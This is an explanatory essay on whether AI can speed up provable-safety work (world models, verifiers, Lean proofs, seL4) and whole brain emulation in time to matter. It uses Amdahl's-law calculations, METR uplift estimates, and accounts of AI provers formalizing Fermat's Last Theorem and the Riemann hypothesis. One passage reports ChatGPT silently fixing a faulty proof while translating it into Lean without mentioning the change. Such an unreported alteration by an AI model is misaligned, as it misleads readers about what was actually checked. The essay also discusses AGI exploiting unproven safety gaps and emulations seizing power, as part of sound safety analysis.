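# Whether AI can speed up provable-safety and brain-emulation programs in time to matter

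## Provable safety and brain emulation, and why both are slow

Some researchers see provable safety and whole brain emulation as routes to powerful AI that people could trust. Provable safety aims to produce mathematical proofs, checkable by computer, that AI systems or the systems around them meet stated safety requirements. Whole brain emulation aims to reproduce a particular brain's internal dynamics in software, so that the copy behaves as the original did. Both programs have moved slowly. The best-known proof about a working piece of software took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm with about 300 neurons.

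AI might speed up both programs. Whether this would help with safety depends on whether the speedup is large enough for them to finish before AI systems acquire dangerous capability, meaning the ability to do large-scale harm or to automate most AI research. An AI system good enough to finish the work may already be the kind of system the work was supposed to make safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers mostly test AI systems by trying to provoke bad behavior and fixing what they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such testing cannot give enough confidence in systems that could do serious damage. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also apply only while real conditions resemble those of the test. A driverless car may cover a million miles safely and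 then meet human drivers who have learned to drive aggressively around it.

The proposed alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof therefore applies to a real grid or car only as far as the world model is accurate.

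*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), an essay written while Dalrymple directed the UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, gives the example of an AI system that decides when a power grid's batteries charge and which plants run. The specification might require that voltage never drops below a certain level and that the grid always keeps a certain number of minutes of backup power. The world model consists of equations for the physical limits and relationships of that grid. The AI system has to supply a proof that its actions keep these quantities within bounds under every condition the equations allow, and a separate proof checker has to accept the proof before the controller goes live. The operator then keeps comparing the real grid with the model, because the guarantee lapses once the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues want a simple, trustworthy backup controller to take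 over at that point, since nobody can safely just switch off software that is steering a car or balancing a grid.

The framework also includes a formula for how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps within the model, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step, the guarantee is about 92% after a day (86,400 steps) and less than one in a trillion after a year. The real odds could be far better, since a modelling error need not cause a blackout, but the proof would not establish that. One remedy in the framework is to deploy a system only for a short period and verify it again before the next.

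Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model only makes them explicit, which seems right. They add that the most feared scenarios involve AI that plans reliably in the real world, so if those scenarios are possible, accurate models must be too. This second answer is weaker, because a model good enough for an AI system to act on may be inside a neural network in a form that no person can read. They partly concede this for human behavior, where they doubt that any model can be both readable and highly accurate. To work around this, they propose a world model that allows a set of behaviors for each person and a verifier that covers all of them.

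### Proofs that a computer can check

Help from AI looks most natural for the verifier, because a computer can check the proofs an AI writes. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a program writes a proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. As long as the kernel is sound, someone relying on a Lean proof need not trust its author or even understand the proof. Kernels can be very small. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line checker for Metamath, another proof system.

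Finding a proof is the hard part, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With two symbols, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of length 40, about a trillion. If someone can split the problem into two halves of length 20, the search shrinks to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, about two million. Most of the skill lies in choosing good splits. An error-prone AI system can still be useful because checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the system has to try again.

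The kernel does not check whether the theorem was the right one to prove. A proof about software shows that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, and someone has to get that statement right. The specification is part of the trusted base, everything that must be right, without being proved, for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. The trusted base also includes the kernel, the hardware and any world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

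### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe systems are necessary as well as useful. Their subtitle calls them "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they reason, any safety property of it that has no proof can be violated. They add that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find a way to do so, and that a malicious one will use it.

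This falls short of the subtitle's claim. The theorem is about whether a proof exists, and a system can be safe even if nobody has found its proof. The theorem also covers only the computer as the axioms describe it, whereas an attacker can tamper with the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro see both gaps. To deal with tampering, they want hardware with its own proofs of tamper detection. On undiscovered proofs, they argue that people without an explicit proof must act on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manufacture both. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it supports the narrower claim that proof is the only path that guarantees control, and something short of a guarantee might still be enough. Eight months later both men co-wrote a milder paper with Dalrymple and others, which recommends a portfolio of methods that includes testing.

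The plan is enormous. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI in use would generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, other tools would turn these into ordinary code with a proof of compliance, and secure hardware everywhere would run only code that had such a proof. DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories would get similar locks. They admit that some of the components do not exist yet, and that an AI system may already have to be at AGI level to convert all of its own black-box knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late. Their other route is to have a second AI system study the first one's trained network and extract its algorithms (mechanistic interpretability). They were hopeful about this in 2023 because the field was moving fast.

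### What one proof cost

The seL4 microkernel is the clearest example of how much work proofs took before AI could help. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. By 2009, seL4's makers had proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification states. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

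Some of that work would not need repeating. The team spent about nine of the 20 person-years on tools and libraries, and it expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about six. The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through student projects and a port to another processor before the proof work on that code began in earnest. It did not cover the assembly code or 1,200 lines of start-up code, and it assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

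Work on the seL4 proofs has continued since 2009. On 21 August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends them, completed the security proofs for another type of processor, 64-bit Arm. For that processor, it had proved in 2024 that the code matches its specification, and in 2025 that the kernel enforces integrity, which stops one program from tampering with another's data. The last security proof covered confidentiality, which stops a program from learning information without authorization. A proof about how the system starts up on Arm is still under way. In June 2026, after years of work, Proofcraft also verified seL4's real-time version for the first time, on a different type of processor. Porting that proof to Arm is the next step.

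Dates like these reflect money and staffing as well as difficulty. Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. But new processors and large new features have kept creating proof work, even for a small program that experts designed with verification in mind. A neural network with billions of learned parameters has no comparable design to check it against.

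### The emulation chain

Provable safety tries to establish in advance what a new kind of system will do. Emulation avoids this problem by copying a system people already know, a human being. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way.

Emulating a brain is more demanding than simulating one. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The state changes by some rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, while an emulation also has to follow the same rule f, up to a relabelling of the states. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference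 with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

With present methods the work forms a chain:

1. Technicians chemically fix the brain after death, so that its structure survives.
2. They cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, typically with an electron microscope.
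3. Software lines up the images and divides them into separate cells. This step is segmentation.
4. People correct the software's mistakes, such as a neuron cut in two or two neurons merged into one. This is proofreading, and it yields a connectome, which Jain and Lichtman (2026) define as the complete map of synaptic connections, synapses being the sites where neurons communicate.
5. Researchers add a functional model, the rules for how each neuron responds and changes. They need recordings from living brains for this, because a connectome alone does not contain the rules.
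6. A computer runs the result, connected to a simulated or robotic body and an environment.

A weakness in any step of brain emulation spoils the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, because the weights are useless without rules for using them and the rules are useless without the weights. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a case where only the last step, running the simulation, was strong. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They had to extrapolate the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

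Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought, given a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. This assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the finer details stop mattering. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. At their 2007 workshop, most experts in an informal poll placed the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemical concentrations inside cells. The data a scan would have to capture differ greatly across that range.

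### Why some people count emulation as a safety strategy

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulations are a relatively known quantity. They have human values because they are copies of humans, so nobody has to work out how to specify those values. A project could also test the same emulated person repeatedly from the same starting point, copy the ones it trusts, and run them fast. If the leading project is four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations think a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of thinking time, some of which they could spend designing safe AI.

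Salamon also named the main dangers. Copies of a single person could seize power, and a government could reset its emulated citizens whenever their goals drifted. Emulation research may also speed up brain-like AI, because both need the same computers, brain images and neuroscience. Salamon leaned towards thinking emulation would improve the odds but was least certain whether anyone could make it come first.

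The 2026 memo is harsher and calls the safety case weak. It estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which would make emulated thinking tens to hundreds of times more expensive than ordinary human thinking. The memo also raises a problem for the "known quantity" argument. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, with altered emotions and personality. An emulation has human values built in only if the copy is accurate, so most of the safety benefit comes only when the emulation is finished. Schons, who took up the subject out of concern about AI risk, is now less certain that emulation would help with it, given how fast AI is developing.

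### From the 2008 roadmap to 2025

Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 counting neighboring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to their report, says everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit in one workshop room.

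Brain emulation is a small field, but it has made a lot of progress. In 2008 electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once, and now they can record several thousand. Optical methods have gone from recording a few thousand neurons to about a million in a mouse's cortex. Researchers have moved from the connectome of a tiny worm to complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even so, mapping is slow. A fruit fly's brain is the size of a poppy seed and has about 140,000 neurons. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, mapping one took six years and involved hundreds of scientists, several AI tools and a worldwide community of proofreaders.

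Much work remains after a brain's wiring has been mapped. The connectome of the worm C. elegans has been available for nearly four decades, but the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, and only while it is held still. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating the brain function of a small animal is several years off and that a human emulation might come within our lifetime. Schons, quoted in the 2026 memo, estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, with a possible delay of another 20 to 50 years. This estimate already allows for help from AI, which Schons expects to bring extraordinary acceleration in some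 places, but Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in sequence.

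## How to calculate the time AI saves on a program

AI can speed up one part of a program a hundredfold and still save little time if that part was short or if other work was delaying the program. A few calculations can turn claims about faster proofs or faster tracing into finish dates.

### Stages done one after another

The basic rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it in 1967. It was about computers, but it applies to any job whose stages follow one another. Let p be the share of the original time that a stage took, and s the factor by which the stage has become faster. Then:

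new time ÷ old time = p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …

A ten-year program might spend 70 percent of its time, or seven years, on work that AI may learn to do, such as writing proofs or tracing neurons through brain images, and the other three years on everything else. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the seven years shrink to 0.07 years, about 26 days, and the program takes 3.07 years. Even if AI does its part instantly, the program still takes three years.

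| Speedup of the 70 percent | Years, if the other work stays as slow as before | Years, if the other work goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2× | 6.5 | 5 |
| 10× | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 100× | 3.07 | 1.57 |
| Infinite | 3 | 1.5 |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup saves about seven and a half months, and any further speedup saves less than one more month. At that point, doubling the speed of the other work would save a year and a half.

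The three years are this program's serial floor, the time it would still need if everything AI can speed up took no time. The floor drops if AI becomes able to speed up more of the work, so a figure based on the abilities of 2026 models may be too high for 2028.

Amdahl's law also explains why Schons doubts that gains will multiply across the dozens of steps in brain emulation. Gains multiply when they apply to the same work. If software halves the number of tracing errors and also halves the time a person needs to fix each one, proofreading goes four times faster. But the times of successive steps add up. If nine steps in a chain of ten one-year steps become a thousand times faster, the chain still takes just over a year, which is about ten times faster than before.

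The shares in the formula have to be shares of calendar time, but published figures often count effort. The 20 person-years behind the seL4 proof could have been ten people working for two years or four people working for five. AI that halves the effort may save much less than half the time if the team was mostly waiting for something else.

### Overlap, money and ambition

Most real programs start one stage before the previous one ends. Suppose that imaging a brain takes four years and tracing its neurons takes seven, but tracing can start after six months, when the first images are ready. The two stages would take 11 years in strict sequence, but with the overlap they take seven and a half. If AI makes tracing a hundred times faster, tracing catches up with imaging and has to wait for new images, so the work ends shortly after the last image, a little over four years in. The speedup saves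 about three and a half years, compared with nearly seven in the strict sequence, because much of the tracing already overlapped with the imaging. An overlapping program takes as long as its longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before.

Money can shorten some stages that AI cannot. If imaging needs 100 microscope-years, ten microscopes take ten years and 50 take two. A well-funded program can therefore have a much lower serial floor than a poorly funded one, which is one reason the budget for mapping a mouse brain affects the schedule. Adding microscopes has limits, since they have to be built and people have to be trained to run them.

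Other stages take time that AI can't shorten. Lab-grown cells mature at their own rate. An experiment that follows a neuron's changes for a month lasts a month, and laboratories can run many of these at once only if none needs another's result first. Building trust can also require waiting. A grid operator who wants to see a new controller get through a winter has to wait for a winter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the maker of the Claude models uses them in its own research, gives the example of a drug: no amount of intelligence can observe its effects over decades of use before those decades have passed. The wait for trust is more flexible than the wait for cells to mature, because a frightened government can decide to wait less.

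Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but jobs tend to grow when the work gets faster. If tracing becomes a hundred times faster and the team keeps its ten-year schedule, it can trace a hundred times as much tissue in the same seven years, but it will not finish any sooner. Anthropic reports a similar case on a smaller scale. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have done this work without AI, so the fixes did not take four years off any project the company had planned.

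Whether this kind of growth helps depends on the goal. A team that moves from a fly's brain to a mouse's has made progress towards emulating a human brain. But if easier proofs lead a software maker to add features that also need proofs, it may be no closer to a finished, verified system. A finish date is meaningful only if the people calculating it have defined what counts as finished.

### When the speedup arrives late

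So far the speedup has applied from the first day. In reality these programs are already under way and most of the help they hope for has yet to come. Measure the remaining work W in years at the old pace, and let s(t) be the speedup of the whole program at time t. The program ends when the speedup, summed over time, equals the remaining work:

∫ s(t) dt = W

Suppose a program has 20 years of work left at its normal pace at the start of 2027. It runs at that pace through 2027 and at ten times that pace from then on. At the end of 2027 it has 19 years of work left, which take 1.9 years at the new pace, so it ends in late November 2029.

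If the tenfold speedup comes a year later, at the start of 2029, the program ends in October 2030. Each year the speedup is late pushes the end back by almost a year. A hundredfold speedup from the start of 2028 would finish the work in early March of that year. An even larger one could save only about ten more weeks, because work that waits for the speedup cannot end before the speedup arrives.

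To finish by the start of 2028, the program would need a twentyfold speedup from 1 January 2027. If it ran at its normal pace until July, it would need a 39-fold speedup for the remaining six months. A program that has to finish before a particular date, such as the date when AI acquires dangerous capability, needs a larger speedup with every month it spends at its normal pace.

These speedups are for the whole program, so the serial floor limits them. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the stages that AI cannot speed up take less than a tenth of the original time, and a twentyfold speedup only if they take less than a twentieth. If those stages take 30 percent of the 20 years, and nobody can overlap them or pay to run them in parallel, the program cannot end before the start of 2033, however fast AI does the rest.

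A sudden jump to tenfold is also a simplification, because speedups tend to grow as new models come out. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) estimates the size of one such step. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear score, so a messier program would probably gain less.

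If the pace of the 20-year program doubled every January from 2028 on, which is a generous assumption, the program would complete one year of work in 2027, then two, four and eight, for a total of 15 by the end of 2030. The remaining five would take under four months at sixteen times the original pace, so the program would end in April 2031. That is well over a year later than with the single jump to ten times the original pace, even though the final pace is higher.

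### Why faster tasks overstate faster programs

Most published speedups compare how long a task, such as writing a proof, writing a piece of code or tracing a neuron, takes with and without AI. Using that ratio as the speedup of the whole program in the finish-date formula is a mistake, and it usually overstates the time AI saves.

Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, since the timed task is only part of the job. People also choose which tasks to give to AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate how much time the agent had saved them. The estimated time savings for seven people ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but these figures cover only the tasks for which they used the agent.

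People also take on some work only because AI has made it quick. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes the gap to people using AI to build things like an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken a long time by hand but does not matter much to the project.

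These estimates are self-reports, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Later trials instead risked underestimating the speedup. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed tasks where AI probably helped most. A measured task speedup can therefore understate how much AI speeds up the task and still overstate how much it speeds up the program.

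Anthropic is the best example for tracing a gain from a single task to a whole program. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this might increase research output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the modelling. If coding was half of a researcher's job before AI, and nothing else got faster, then under a standard economic model the researcher's total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. Adjusting for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

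This is more than Amdahl's law allows. If coding is half the job, even instant coding would only double the output. Kwa's model gives a higher number because it lets researchers substitute code for thinking, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of working out which one to run. Kwa argues that the eightfold figure is evidence for this, since researchers strictly limited by other work would have no use for more than twice as much code. That is a fair point if the extra code is good. Kwa concedes that it may not be, and that if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the estimate drops to around two.

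Amdahl's stricter version probably fits provable safety and emulation better, because more tracing cannot make up for a slice of brain that nobody has imaged, nor more proofs for a specification that nobody has written.

Researchers also need computing power to run their experiments, and AI that writes code does not supply it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that research progress is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On that formula, an eightfold gain in code, which makes Kwa's researchers 2.8 times as productive, speeds up the research program about 1.8 times. The exponents are a guess, and Redwood Research regards quite different ones as plausible.

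METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of the overall pace. It estimates that Anthropic progressed on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate is only roughly comparable to the eightfold figure because METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes some help from AI.

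AI also doesn't account for all of the doubling. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power as well. The two figures differ partly in what they credit to AI, since on Tadepalli's account AI's help made the extra computing power worth buying.

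AI research is about as easy to speed up with AI as any field. Nearly all of it happens on computers, a company can buy more of whatever runs short, and according to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Writing proofs is similar in many ways. Brain emulation has to wait for microscopes and living animals, so a given speedup in tracing neurons will probably shorten the whole program by much less.

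## AI theorem provers and the formalization of mathematics in Lean

Provable safety needs many proofs, and pure mathematics offers the best evidence of how fast AI can now write them. Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

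### How an AI prover works

In an AI prover, a language model reads a theorem stated in Lean and writes a proof, or sometimes only the next step. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the attempt. After a rejection the model tries again, which takes only computing time. An accepted proof can join the training data for the next version of the model.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempted problems that earlier versions had failed to solve, Lean checked the attempts, and the successful proofs helped train a better model, which then tried the remaining problems. In each round of the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not, and training made the model more likely to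 write proofs like the verified ones.

A model learns nothing from a problem if all 32 attempts score 0, as happens with hard theorems. Splitting a theorem into smaller ones helps, because each piece needs a much shorter search. For example, to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, one can prove that it is divisible by 2, that it is divisible by 3, and that any number divisible by both is divisible by 6. Lean lets an author write this outline first and put "sorry" wherever a proof is missing. In DeepSeek's system, a large general-purpose model wrote the outlines and a much smaller model filled the gaps one at a time. The smaller theorems also served as training problems, since they were easier than the originals.

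Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this kind of system famous. With a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof only had to prove them. *Nature* published the paper on it in November 2025, according to the Lean project's timeline. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it and trained on them. Ren and colleagues say their own training on subgoals follows the same principle.

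Provers have improved quickly since then. In April 2025 DeepSeek's model set a record on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate contest, by solving 49 of 658. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 19 months later.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took more than a year to repair. The corrected 129-page proof appeared in 1995. Putting such a proof into Lean means writing out every step a human reader would skip, along with all the earlier mathematics it relies on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project in 2024 to formalize a proof of the theorem in Lean and hoped to finish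 in five years.

In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave them only occasional high-level instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Their first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng's team got further with Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph that links each theorem statement to the ones its proof relies on. An agent consults the graph to decide what to prove next, so it does not have to remember the whole project. Prove2Me also keeps a plain-language description of every theorem, which helps agents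 find results they can reuse. Because Lean lets agents use a theorem before it has been proved, one agent can build on a result while another is still proving it.

Buzzard's project, a human baseline, had been running for about two years without finishing, so the agents were at least 65 times as fast. Compared with the project's five-year target, which Buzzard had come to doubt it would meet, the agents were about 165 times as fast.

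These ratios are generous to the agents because the two projects had different goals. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had already written up, while Buzzard's group is formalizing a more modern proof and wants code that other mathematicians can use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge that Anthropic's code probably has little ongoing value, and Buzzard is continuing the human project. The paper also describes a case from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres. The people already working on that theorem tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and rewrote it themselves with AI help.

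Buzzard was more positive when Anthropic asked for comment, and said that such AI-written code is now "robust enough to be built upon". In November 2026, the startup Axiom Math released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, an attempt at reusable code that turns a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a single library of about 16 million lines. If mathematicians and their AI tools start to build on it, the complaint about throwaway code will be much weaker.

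Both Fermat efforts also started from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which has 2.5 million lines and took volunteers years to write. Neither ratio includes that time. A field without a comparable library would have to build one first, though AI could help with that too.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into basic units called finite simple groups, and the classification theorem lists all of them. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

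Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company formalized the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines. This took more people than formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem did, and the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, names 31 contributors. The agents began with a blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and divided the work into 108 milestones.

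Nobody had seriously tried this project before, so there is no human baseline to compare with the 24 days, and a speedup cannot be calculated. In November 2024, a participant in a Lean discussion called it "hopeless" to get people to do it, given the proof's length, and guessed that AI might soon do a decent job of it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Like the 800 fixes Claude made at Anthropic, this work would otherwise not have happened.

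The project also found problems in the human proof. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved it in a different way.

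### How Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem. In autoformalization, an AI system translates the theorem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can pass every later check.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example of a theorem mistranslated into Lean. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI system could easily prove its negation, and a careless reader would mistake that for a computer-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

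A statement can also be wrong in a way that makes it easier to prove. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee that a controller never draws more energy from a battery than the battery holds. An AI system translates this as "charge minus draw is at least zero", with both quantities as natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0. The statement is therefore true of every controller, including one that tries to draw five units from a battery holding two. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it, but the proof gives the engineer no information about the controller.

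Careful readers catch errors like these when the statement is short, but some statements are very long. The file that states Axiom's classification theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But a proof would not rule out a definition so loose that it let in extra groups, because the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove.

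A formal proof sometimes covers less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

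A written argument can be wrong even when the accompanying Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the correction and returned a valid proof.

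Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean code requires five, which is a weaker result and rests on a somewhat different calculation. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and Avigad and colleagues think there is little doubt that the result is correct. But because of the mismatch, readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate steps still have to check them.

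Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. No translator can therefore be right on every possible text. The result does not establish how often a good translator would fail on an ordinary page of mathematics or an ordinary engineering requirement, and that rate matters more in practice.

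### The Riemann hypothesis

The agents had human proofs to follow for Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, but not for the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. His timeline of the main ideas begins on 6 October, about six weeks earlier. A speedup figure would be meaningless here, because people had failed to find a proof for 167 years and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed.

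Checking the proof does have a rough human comparison. Reviewers needed months of work on Wiles's proof, and Lean's community certified Alpöge's in about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that this took four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did.
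3. The theorem in Alpöge's code had to be identical to the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof had to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Machine checking can be very quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the entire proof.

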